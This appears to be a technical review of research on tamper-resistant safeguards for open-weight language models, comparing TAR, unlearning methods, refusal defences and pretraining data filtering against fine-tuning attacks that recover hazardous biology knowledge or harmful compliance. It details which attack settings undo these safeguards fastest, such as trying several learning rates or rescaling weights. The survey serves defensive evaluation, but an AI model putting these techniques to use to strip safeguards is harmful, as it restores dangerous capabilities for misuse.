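Tamirisa and colleagues built TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two stages. The first stage, unlearning, trains the model so that hazardous text produces random internal activations. This stage alone cut the model's score on WMDP-Bio from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6% on average.

TAR then trains against simulated attacks. In each of 750 rounds, it fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and examines the attacked model at several points. It then returns to the weights from before the attack and changes them so that the attack would have been less effective. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 further steps would take too much compute, so TAR calculates how to shift the attacked weights and applies the same shift to the original ones. Another part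 of the training keeps the model good at ordinary text.

On large models, MLAC had raised the attacker's loss for only a few steps. TAR instead aims for high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its guesses evenly over all possible next tokens. Loss has no upper limit, so a defence can raise the average loss by making it enormous at a few steps. Entropy has a maximum, and in Tamirisa and colleagues' training runs the defended model eventually reached it at every step of the simulated attack.

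They then ran 26 fine-tuning attacks, by default 500 steps long, and averaged the results:

| Model | General score at release | WMDP-Bio at release | WMDP-Bio after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU (unlearning) | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| LLMU (unlearning) | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

(The undefended model has the same biology score in both columns, so the last one probably repeats its score at release.)

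TAR did far better than the other defences on this measure, but it lowered the general score by 12.6 points, or nearly a fifth. That is almost twice the loss that Hossain and colleagues allow an attacker to cause. A weaker setting of TAR kept the general score at 62.5%, and its biology score after attack was 39.9%. The stronger setting lowered the general score by a further 7.8 points and added 4.7 points of resistance. The loss of general capability helps explain why TAR came last in TamperTest, which multiplies safety by general capability.

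Some attacks also failed because they broke the model. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when the biology score stayed low after an attack, the general score was low too. They reasonably argue that this is a problem for the attacker, but it also affects harmless users, who have to keep hazardous text out of their training data. Clean data did not cause this damage. When the team fine-tuned the biology version of TAR on economics texts, its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

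### Attacks outside TAR's training

An average over 26 attacks can hide a few that work. An earlier version of TAR failed against one type of attack, which trained the model on harmless text and then on biology, bringing its WMDP-Bio score to 58.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the attacks simulated during training and retrained the model. The full 500-step attacks then reached only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

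They take this as a sign that defenders can patch weaknesses one at a time. It also means that the published average describes a model whose known weaknesses the team had already tried to patch. The team could do this only before release. The final version still resisted LoRA-style attacks and some unfamiliar learning rates unevenly.

TAR's protection extended well beyond the 64 steps it trained against. In one attack, the attacker's loss stayed high for all 1,000 steps, whereas the loss on the LLMU model dropped to the level of recovery in under 20. Training against longer simulated attacks, from 8 steps up to 16, 32 and 64, kept the loss flat for longer. A defender can therefore gain resistance by using more compute, but the gain is small relative to the compute used. TAR's training includes about 48,000 simulated attack steps (750 rounds of 64), and the protection is dependable for about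 500 steps.

### A different order of examples

That figure of 500 comes from a correction. In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues published an audit of TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the audit overturned conclusions from the original tests of both defences by repeating the attacks with other random seeds, or by changing the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or data.

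For TAR, changing the order of the attack's examples was enough to change the result at 1,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a data-loading program had been replacing their random seeds with a default one, so the attacks in their tests had included only example orders from TAR's training. After fixing the fault, they ran the same 1,000-step attack five times with different orders. The loss stayed flat for 500 steps and then varied much more between runs. The corrected paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps of fine-tuning".

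The team found another mistake after the first release. The ordinary text they had used to preserve general capability contained a significant amount of hazardous material, which left the model vulnerable to prompt-based attacks. They cleaned the data, retrained the models and no longer saw the problem.

A defence that fails only for some random seeds still increases the compute an attack needs, but only in proportion to the number of tries. Suppose a 1,000-step attack succeeds with one in five random orderings of the training examples. An attacker would need five tries on average, or 5,000 steps, and could then keep the successful model for good. A tester who ran the attack once would have an 80% chance of reporting that the safeguard held.

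### Steps to recovery at five learning rates

In February 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compared a wider range of unlearning methods, testing earlier defences alongside their own, SpecDef. They used models that other researchers had trained and published, including collections by Che and colleagues (2025) and Fan and colleagues (2025), so that flaws in their own copies would not make a method look worse.

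The attack trained each model on 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio, six at a time, and the team tested it on another 255. A run ended early if the model got more than 60% of the test questions right, or if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled, since the attacker would then have broken the model. Otherwise the run stopped after 510 steps, or three passes through the questions. An entry of 510 in the published table therefore means that the run reached this limit without meeting either condition, and the table below gives it as "over 510". The other figures are averages of three runs. The learning rates are multiples of the lowest one.

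| Model | Score at release | Lowest rate | 5 times | 8 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| Representation rerouting | 25.1% | 300 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | over 510 | 63 | 43 | 40 | 30 |
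| NPO | 28.2% | over 510 | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | over 510 | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | over 510 | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine defences lasted for the whole test. TAR looked especially strong, as its score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% in 510 steps. At ten times that learning rate, the same model passed 60% in 66 steps, although each step took no more data or compute.

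An attacker can try several learning rates and keep the best result. Running all five for the full 510 steps would take 2,550 steps, fewer than a single run in Zloczower and colleagues' tests. The compute-to-recovery of a model therefore depends on the smallest number in its row, and a test at one low rate says very little about it. By this standard, ELM lasted 20 steps and TAR 66, the longest of the nine. (A model with filtered pretraining data lasted longer still, at 126 steps.)

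An attack can need more steps at a higher learning rate. NPO-SAM took 43 steps to undo at ten times the lowest rate and 63 at thirty times. A tester therefore has to keep raising the rate until the attack starts to do worse. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues did so, since rates above the highest one in the table made training unstable.

Two of the averages are misleading because they count unfinished runs as if they had succeeded at step 510. The published average for GradDiff at five times the lowest rate is 223 steps, with a standard deviation of 248, which would result from two runs of about 80 steps and one that ran to the limit. If so, the typical run was much shorter than 223 steps, while the true average was higher. The average of 300 steps for representation rerouting similarly fits two runs of about 195 steps and one unfinished run. Medians would avoid the problem.

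The threshold of 60% is also unusually high. The undefended model scored 48.2% before any attack, so a model had to beat that score to count as recovered. At the highest rate, the undefended model reached 60% in 10 steps, after training on only 60 questions. That can't have taught it much biology, so part of what the attack restores is probably skill at this kind of quiz. Comparing each defence with the undefended row is therefore fairer. At the highest rate, TAR took between six and seven times as many steps as the undefended model, and ELM took twice as many. Smaller differences mean little, because the step counts come in units of ten and a score of 60% on 255 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points.

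The table also gives a rough sample-to-recovery. At six questions per step, 66 steps use 396 questions, none repeated because this is less than one pass through the training set. The attack on ELM used 120 questions. These are upper limits, since the attacker might have managed with fewer questions and more passes.

The TAR result and the original tests, in which 500-step attacks reached only 35.2% on average, can both be correct, though they seem to conflict. The quiz questions that attackers train on may be quite unlike the text in TAR's simulated attacks. The original figure is also an average over attacks, while the 66-step figure comes from the best of five settings.

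### Refusals under the same attack

TAR and RepNoise also exist in versions that protect a model's refusals. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues attacked both with harmful questions and answers, and counted the steps until a classifier rated more than 60% of a model's responses as harmful:

| Model | Lowest rate | 5 times | 8 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 293 | 96 | 76 | 63 | 40 |
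| TAR | over 2,597 | 103 | 76 | 76 | 46 |
| RepNoise | over 2,597 | 216 | 143 | 130 | 63 |

At the lowest rate, TAR appears to last more than eight times as long as an ordinary Llama model. At the highest, it lasts 46 steps and the ordinary model lasts 40, but the models were tested only every ten steps, so this difference isn't meaningful. Tamirisa and colleagues' own results for refusals were also modest. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary one. The TAR model's conversation score had already dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before the attacks.

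RepNoise did somewhat better here, but the comparison is loose because it uses a Llama 2 model and the undefended model is newer. The classifier also sometimes labels garbled text as harmful, so the team checked perplexity too.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has no academic defence added, shows the same dependence on settings. With LoRA, its refusals lasted 580 steps at the lowest of three learning rates and 193 at the highest. In another configuration they lasted 70 steps.

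### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack fixed and let it keep running. They expected the defences to wear off because all fifteen they surveyed, twelve of them from 2025 or later, were built on limited assumptions about the attacker. Some train the model to keep refusing when its weights or activations shift by a small amount. Others scramble the activations that harmful text produces at the time the defence is applied. A third group, which includes TAR, simulates a short attack, and a fourth ties harmful training to a loss of general capability. After release, attackers don't have to stay within these assumptions, and enough training can move the weights far from where they started.

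They tested six of the fifteen:

- Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the model's activations.
- VAA disturbs the weights instead, and pays extra attention to the safety examples the model handles worst.
- SAM-unlearning trains the model to unlearn while its weights shift slightly.
- Booster simulates one step of harmful training and penalizes any progress the attacker makes in it.
- CTRAP also simulates one step, and trains the resulting model to give a fixed error message in ordinary conversation.
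- SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests fluently but off the subject, so that harmful training should damage its ability to follow instructions.

The team applied each defence to four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B. It attacked each model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 attacks on defended models, each 3,375 steps long, and 12 on undefended ones. The attacks on Booster and CTRAP were thousands of times longer than those the two defences simulate. At each checkpoint, the team used StrongREJECT to rate the model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

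Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, but a rise alone is a weak criterion because defended models start near zero and can hardly go lower. The size of the rise, which averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended with harmfulness within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

The delay was also short, since harmfulness in most defended runs rose over the same range of training tokens as in the undefended model.

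General capability varied more. These are four runs at the highest learning rate:

| Model and defence | Harmfulness | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 with Vaccine | 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| Qwen3 with VAA | peak of 0.363, then 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| Zephyr with VAA | never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

Attacking Vaccine on Llama-2 produced a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the released one, possibly because the extra training repaired some damage from the defence. Whether CTRAP on Zephyr held depends on the minimum general score the tester sets. With VAA on Qwen3, the attacked model lost 44% of its general score, which also fell at the other two learning rates, so the defence denied the attacker a useful model even though harmfulness rose.

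VAA on Zephyr is the only clear success, but by release it had cut the model's general score by more than a third. Ordinary Zephyr was more harmful at release than most of the defended versions.

The attack in these tests was far from the strongest possible. It trained only on harmful examples and did nothing to protect general capability, so a more careful attacker might have lost less of it. The defences may not have been the best versions available either. The team had to adapt SAM-unlearning, which was designed to remove biology knowledge, to protect refusals instead. For four of the defences, the team also chose the settings partly by their scores on the same general questions it later used to judge them.

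The tests were limited to one random seed, a fixed set of 9,000 examples and a single dataset for all the attacks. None of the six defences scrambles activations.

### How much data, and what kind

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, varied the amount and kind of data available to the attacker. They trained Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to forget a collection of scientific abstracts and code over 100 successive requests. They used gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the text it should forget. The model's accuracy on that text fell from 78.9% to zero.

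They then retrained the model on three kinds of data. One was the deleted text itself. Another was similar text that the model should have kept, and the third was unrelated. The amounts ran from 10% to 100% of the size of the deleted collection, and the table shows the accuracy on the deleted text afterwards:

| Amount of data | Deleted text | Similar text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
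| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Each column is a recovery curve with data on the horizontal axis. Closing half the gap means reaching an accuracy of 39.5%. An attacker with the deleted text did this using less than 10% of it. By linear interpolation, an attacker would need about 55% of the similar text or about 61% of the unrelated text. Closing nine tenths of the gap means reaching 71%, which takes about 19% of the deleted text or about 94% of the similar text. An attacker with unrelated text never reached 71% in this test.

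The number of samples needed to recover a suppressed capability depends at least as much on the attacker's resources as on the model. An attacker with a few of the right documents needs very little, and one with none can still recover a lot of the capability by using more of another resource.

The columns for similar and unrelated text should be read with care, though, because the unlearning had badly damaged the model. In a run with slightly gentler settings, accuracy on the text the model should have kept fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the model could no longer solve any school mathematics problems. Training such a model on almost any text probably restores its general ability to predict words, including those in the deleted text. No developer would release a model in that state, and the results could be different for a model that works well at release.

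Xu and colleagues found that tests without retraining missed deleted text that could be recovered. Accuracy on that text never rose above 0.03% with rephrased prompts, a jailbreak, five worked examples in the prompt, or compression of the weights to lower precision. Full retraining on the deleted text brought accuracy back to 78.2%.

Stronger unlearning can stop this kind of recovery, but usually by destroying the model. When the unlearning used a learning rate five times higher, retraining on all the deleted text raised accuracy on that text to only 2.1%, but accuracy on the text the model should have kept was just 1.8%. With RMU at the same high rate, accuracy after retraining was 45.5% on the deleted text and 56.8% on the kept text, so the kept text recovered further. However, accuracy on the kept text was only 5.1% before retraining, so this model was also useless at release.

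Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting, targeted forgetting with WAGLE, which changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the deleted text fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining on similar text raised it only to 46.9%. With a stronger setting, it fell to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it to 31.5%. They saw the same pattern on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the hedge is reasonable because the attacker in these runs had none of the deleted text. In their main experiments, a tenth of it was enough to restore performance. Even WAGLE lowered accuracy on the kept text from 65.5% to 55.9%.

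In several runs with gentler unlearning, retraining raised accuracy on the deleted text above its original level of 78.9%, to as high as 83.8%. In such cases, a recovery threshold set at the original accuracy would underestimate the accuracy an attacker can reach.

Neither this experiment nor the one on longer training separates the effect of compute from that of data. Zloczower and colleagues trained for longer on the same examples. Xu and colleagues used more examples, but their retraining runs were brief, so more data probably meant more steps too. To find out whether an attacker can make up for scarce data with extra compute, someone would have to vary the two independently on the same defended model.

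## Experiments with models trained from scratch

Researchers who attack a published model can see its biology score rise, but they usually can't tell whether the attack uncovered knowledge already in the weights or taught the model something new, because few developers publish their training text. Researchers who train a model from scratch know what is in its training text. They can leave a subject out, then train a second model in the same way on text that includes it. The second model is the undefended model needed to set a recovery threshold, and apart from chance, only the missing text can explain a difference between the two.

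Researchers can also use a model that never saw a subject to measure how much text it takes to learn that subject for the first time. If an unlearned model needs only a tenth as much text to relearn the subject, it probably still held most of the knowledge. The anamnesis index is based on the same comparison.

The drawback of training from scratch is the cost, which keeps these models small. The largest, from *Deep Ignorance*, have 6.9 billion parameters, and a compute contract worth $476,000 covered the paper's pretraining runs.

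### Filtering out a subject

O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that had never learned the biology most relevant to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 papers on the subject, built a blocklist of 6,178 terms, and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The blocklist caught 98% of the target documents in a test, but when the test included ordinary web pages, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

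The strong filter deletes everything the blocklist flags, which came to about 8% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter does the same for most of training. In the final phase, which uses higher-quality text, it passes flagged documents to a small classifier and deletes only those that the classifier also rejects. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models went over some of the remaining text twice. These are the WMDP-Bio scores at release:

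| Filter | All questions | Questions that other models could guess | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered models still beat the 25% expected from guessing, even on the harder questions. But when the answer choices were not presented side by side, they scored about the same as guessing. General capability hardly changed. The weakly filtered model scored 44.7% on MMLU, and the unfiltered one scored 45.7%.

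A filtered model could also score lower because the filter removed biology exam questions, leaving less training on the multiple-choice format. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 harmless multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on the harder questions, so the gap between them remained.

### Ten thousand steps of attack

The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers for about 10,000 steps, an attack that would cost a few hundred dollars in rented chips. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models protected by representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as either.

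The filtered models also kept their low biology scores after the team fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text. The same harmless training quickly undid representation rerouting, so an ordinary user could remove that safeguard by accident. Filtering did less well against only one attack, which altered the models' internal activations without changing their weights. Against that attack, rerouting combined with latent adversarial training did better than filtering on multiple-choice questions, but filtering did better when the models weren't shown the answer choices.

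How much larger the attack in *Deep Ignorance* was than earlier ones depends on whether size is measured in training steps or distinct examples. The paper lists ten earlier studies that fine-tuned language models with at least a billion parameters to draw out dangerous biology knowledge. Four of them stopped at 20 steps or fewer. The longest attack ran for 3,000 steps but used only 1,000 distinct examples. Tamirisa and colleagues used the most data, with up to 54,258 examples in 500 steps. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran for 20 times as many steps as theirs but used only about one and a half times as many distinct examples (80,000).

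The gap in which to measure recovery is also small. On the harder questions, only 8.5 points separate the strongly filtered model from the unfiltered one at release. A filtered model recovers half of that gap at a score of 38.9% and nine tenths at 42.3%. These scores differ by 3.4 points, about the same as the test's margin of error, so the test can show whether a filtered model has caught up but not how much of the gap it has closed. The gap is small partly because the unfiltered model knew little biology. The team stopped training once the model passed 50% on the full test, and it scored 43.2% on the harder questions, compared with 64.6% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A more capable model would have more knowledge to recover, and these experiments can't show how long filtering would protect it.

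The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by adding false biology documents to the final phase of training. This slowed the attacks slightly, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On other tests it often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them to recognise biology terms.

### What filtering doesn't cover

O'Brien and colleagues measured how well filtered models use information supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding representation rerouting to a filtered model largely prevented this, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied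 the abstract.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. The researchers point out that an attacker whose search tool can find the right paper could read it directly, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker if the attacker can't understand the paper.

The team also tested filtering against the tendency to comply with harmful requests. It used two models with 1.7 billion parameters that another group had trained, one on ordinary text and one on text without toxic and harmful material. After about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning on harmful answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other on average. It was also much easier to manipulate with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. Filtering probably helped little against fine-tuning because agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so an attacker has little to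 restore. Both models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that larger ones would behave the same way.

### Rewriting the weights

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the main result of *Deep Ignorance* using the same models. They rescaled some of the weights as in their theorems. This rescaling changes how fast a model learns but not what it outputs, and it takes a single pass over those weights and no data or training.

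They made a fast-learning copy of the strongly filtered model and a slow-learning copy of the unfiltered one. They then trained all four models on 1,172 questions from WMDP-Bio, one pass of 293 updates, and tested them on 100 other questions. The scores are averages of three runs:

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on the other questions | Median updates to reach 60% on the training questions |
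|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn fast | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, rewriting closed a ten-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. Slowing the unfiltered model made it look more durable than the filtered one. In their introduction, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of how the weights are scaled. They later limit this conclusion to these runs, which fits the evidence better.

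On the other questions, the rewritten filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered model scored 60%, so rewriting recovered 8.7 of the original 14.7 points. The remaining gap is six questions out of 100, which could easily be due to chance, but the test is too small to show that the gap has closed. These questions measure biology knowledge better than the training questions, which a model can memorize.

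The comparison is also uneven, because the team made the filtered model learn faster but didn't try the same with the unfiltered model. An attacker would use the fastest-learning version of either model, so a fair test of filtering would compare the fastest-learning version of each. If the unfiltered model can also be made to learn faster, the gap could reappear.

The slow copy's result is harder to interpret. Its outputs match those of the unfiltered model, which scored 52.8% on the full WMDP-Bio test before any attack, yet it ended at 42.7% on the 100 other questions. The small sample could explain part of the gap, but the training may have damaged the model as well as teaching it slowly. The researchers tracked only biology accuracy, so they can't tell whether any of the four models kept its general capability.

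This attack also lasted only 293 steps, compared with about 10,000 for the original, and it used quiz questions instead of scientific papers. Quiz questions may be a faster way to raise a quiz score. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues' quiz-question attack, for example, undid a filtered model's safeguard in 126 steps. The 10,000-step figure therefore applies to one kind of attack data and one learning rate, and a worst-case envelope for these models would need to include attacks that rewrite the weights first.

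### What the filter misses

A data filter can miss biology in documents that nobody would label as biology, and one broad enough to catch it also removes useful text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and erase that part after training.

Selective gradient masking reserves part of the network's weights for biology. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, only the reserved weights change. On a sample of text labelled as something else, the model trains with those weights switched off, so that it learns to work without them. All other text, including any biology the labels missed, trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

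The method assumes that biology text missed in labelling will still mostly change the reserved weights, because the related knowledge is already there. The researchers checked this in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more, relative to their size, than English text did.

For the main experiment, they trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens. They compared masking with a weak filter, which deletes the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also deletes medicine, chemistry and earth science. They also applied the unlearning method RMU to a model trained on everything. The attack fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered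 model did:

| Safeguard | Steps to recover | Biology tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Masking | 350 | 92 million |

Undoing the strict filter or the masking took about two thirds as much biology text as the whole training set contained, which was about 137 million tokens. An attacker short of biology text would gain little from starting with the released model.

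An attacker short of compute would gain a lot from starting with the released model. Half of the attack text was about other subjects, so the full attack processed about 184 million tokens, 5% of the size of the training set. The sample-to-recovery is close to the most that any safeguard could achieve, but the compute-to-recovery is far below its maximum, because the released model has already learned English and everything else in Wikipedia.

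The masked model was slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered ones, which alone might explain why it relearned biology slowly. To test this, Shilov and colleagues ran the same attack on earlier copies of the filtered models, from the point in training when their general-knowledge loss was about the same as the masked model's final loss. The masked model took about as many steps to recover as the weakly filtered copy, and for roughly the first 100 steps it was more resistant than the strictly filtered one. Lower general capability therefore doesn't explain most of its resistance.

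The control also suggested that masking had hidden some of the knowledge only superficially. The masked model's biology loss fell faster at first than the weakly filtered copy's, and then the two curves met.

### Measuring leakage

The bilingual models gave Shilov and colleagues a way to measure how much the model learns from text that the labels missed. They first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which showed how well a model predicts Spanish after seeing a given number of Spanish tokens. They could then take a masked model, look up its Spanish loss on that curve and read off the equivalent number of tokens:

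leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens the masked model saw

In one run, the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the researchers erased the reserved part of the model, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 ÷ 144 million, or about 0.7%. A filter's leakage is always 100%, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

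Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when the labels missed up to 40% of the Spanish. These models are tiny, and Spanish is much easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology. Leakage also measures only the knowledge a model has at release, before any attack, so a low figure doesn't show that restoring the knowledge would be slow.

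### Filtering token by token

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, address the same problem with a more precise filter. If a footballer's biography includes two sentences about his knee surgery, a document filter aimed at medicine has to keep or delete the whole biography, while a token filter can remove just those sentences. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

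The experiments used two versions of token filtering. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. For the same loss of medical ability, both versions left models better at biology, a related subject, than document filtering did. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

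The headline result is a 7,000-fold slowdown, a measure of loss-matched compute:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute with which an unfiltered model reaches the same medical loss

If a filtered model took 1,000 units of compute to train and predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 2 units, the slowdown is 500. For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. It grew with model size for both kinds of filter.

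The ratio of 7,000 is uncertain because it probably depends on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the series. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of model size. The largest model would therefore have used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest.

A larger problem is that readers could mistake the slowdown for the compute an attacker needs. Loss-matched compute measures how little the filtered model knows about medicine at release, but an attacker starts from a model that already knows English, biology and chemistry.

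Shilov and colleagues used the same kind of conversion and found that the two measures can differ greatly. An unfiltered model needed about 5% of the full training compute to match the biology loss of one filtered model, 4% to match the other and 1% to match the masked model, which correspond to slowdowns of about 20, 25 and 100 times. But undoing these safeguards took between 85 and 92 million biology tokens, a difference of only 8%.

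Rathi and Radford also measured recovery directly. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model, and picked the learning rate that got there fastest. The table compares the tokens needed with the number needed to undo RMU, both for their largest models and for the Wikipedia models:

| Study | Model size | Safeguard | Tokens to recover, relative to RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
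| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Document filter | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Token filter, loss masking | 3 times |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Token filter, removal | 13 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Weak document filter | 6.5 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Strict document filter | 7 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Selective gradient masking | 7 times |

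Token removal therefore made the model about 13 times as durable as unlearning did, which is a useful improvement but far less than 7,000 times. Document filtering gave an advantage of only 1.5 times, much smaller than in the Wikipedia experiment or in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies removed different subjects with different filters, and part of the difference may come from how much of the subject each filter missed. In a separate test, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels and found that even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

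Larger filtered models had less medical knowledge at release, but the attack needed a smaller share of their original pretraining compute to restore it. This share fell with model size for every safeguard. It fell faster for RMU than for filtering, so the gap between them widened. The researchers also warn that much larger models might learn dangerous material from the few examples that slip past the filter.

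Filtering can also be combined with refusal training. After the same refusal training, a model trained with medical tokens removed from its data refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and refused ordinary questions only slightly more often. The model trained on data filtered by document did worse because it also refused many ordinary questions. The token-filtered model's result eases the worry that a model which knows nothing about a subject might not recognise the questions it should refuse.

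### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Training from scratch has also helped explain why unlearning is so much easier to undo than filtering. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made image classifiers forget particular training images, then fine-tuned them only on the images they were supposed to keep. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, although the attack used none of them. A classifier trained from scratch without those images stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the recovered accuracy must have come from information still in the unlearned classifiers' weights.

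Xu and colleagues restored a badly damaged unlearned model with unrelated text but did not compare it with a model trained from scratch, so their result can't show how much of the recovery came from hidden knowledge.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (November 2026), Luo, Lee and colleagues studied how long such hidden knowledge lasts. They trained small models on text from an invented grammar, so they knew every rule behind it. Each sequence of 16 symbols grows from a single root through four levels of rules, and at every level a symbol can expand in six ways. After a million steps of pretraining, they fine-tuned the models for up to ten million steps on sequences that used only three of the six expansions.

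The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. But when a deleted expansion appeared earlier in a sequence, they still predicted what came next almost as well as before. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning, as random differences between batches slowly shifted the weights. Tripling the learning rate made the models stop producing the deleted expansions about three times sooner and lose the ability to predict what follows them about nine times sooner.

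To measure recovery, the researchers retrained copies of the model saved at different points in the fine-tuning on the full grammar, and trained a new network with random weights the same way. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules the model used, compared with 50% in the original text. This is close to a threshold of closing nine tenths of the gap. Copies saved when the model had stopped using the deleted rules but still held the knowledge recovered the three higher levels of rules faster than the new network learned them, with the largest advantage at the top level. Copies from the end of the fine-tuning had an advantage only at the top level.

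At the lowest level, the fine-tuned model took longer at every point to recover the rules than a new network took to learn them from scratch, even while its knowledge was intact. The new network learned these simple rules in very few steps, whereas the fine-tuned model first had to unlearn a strong tendency to avoid them. The fine-tuned model's anamnesis index would be above 1, wrongly suggesting that the knowledge was gone. Relearning time therefore depends on how strongly training has suppressed a behaviour as well as on how much knowledge remains. This result comes from a single random seed and a very artificial language.

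Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. The model had stopped writing French well before it reached 100 steps of fine-tuning. If they reintroduced French while the model's internal representation of it was still intact, the model recovered the language immediately. Recovery was much slower once that representation had started to degrade.

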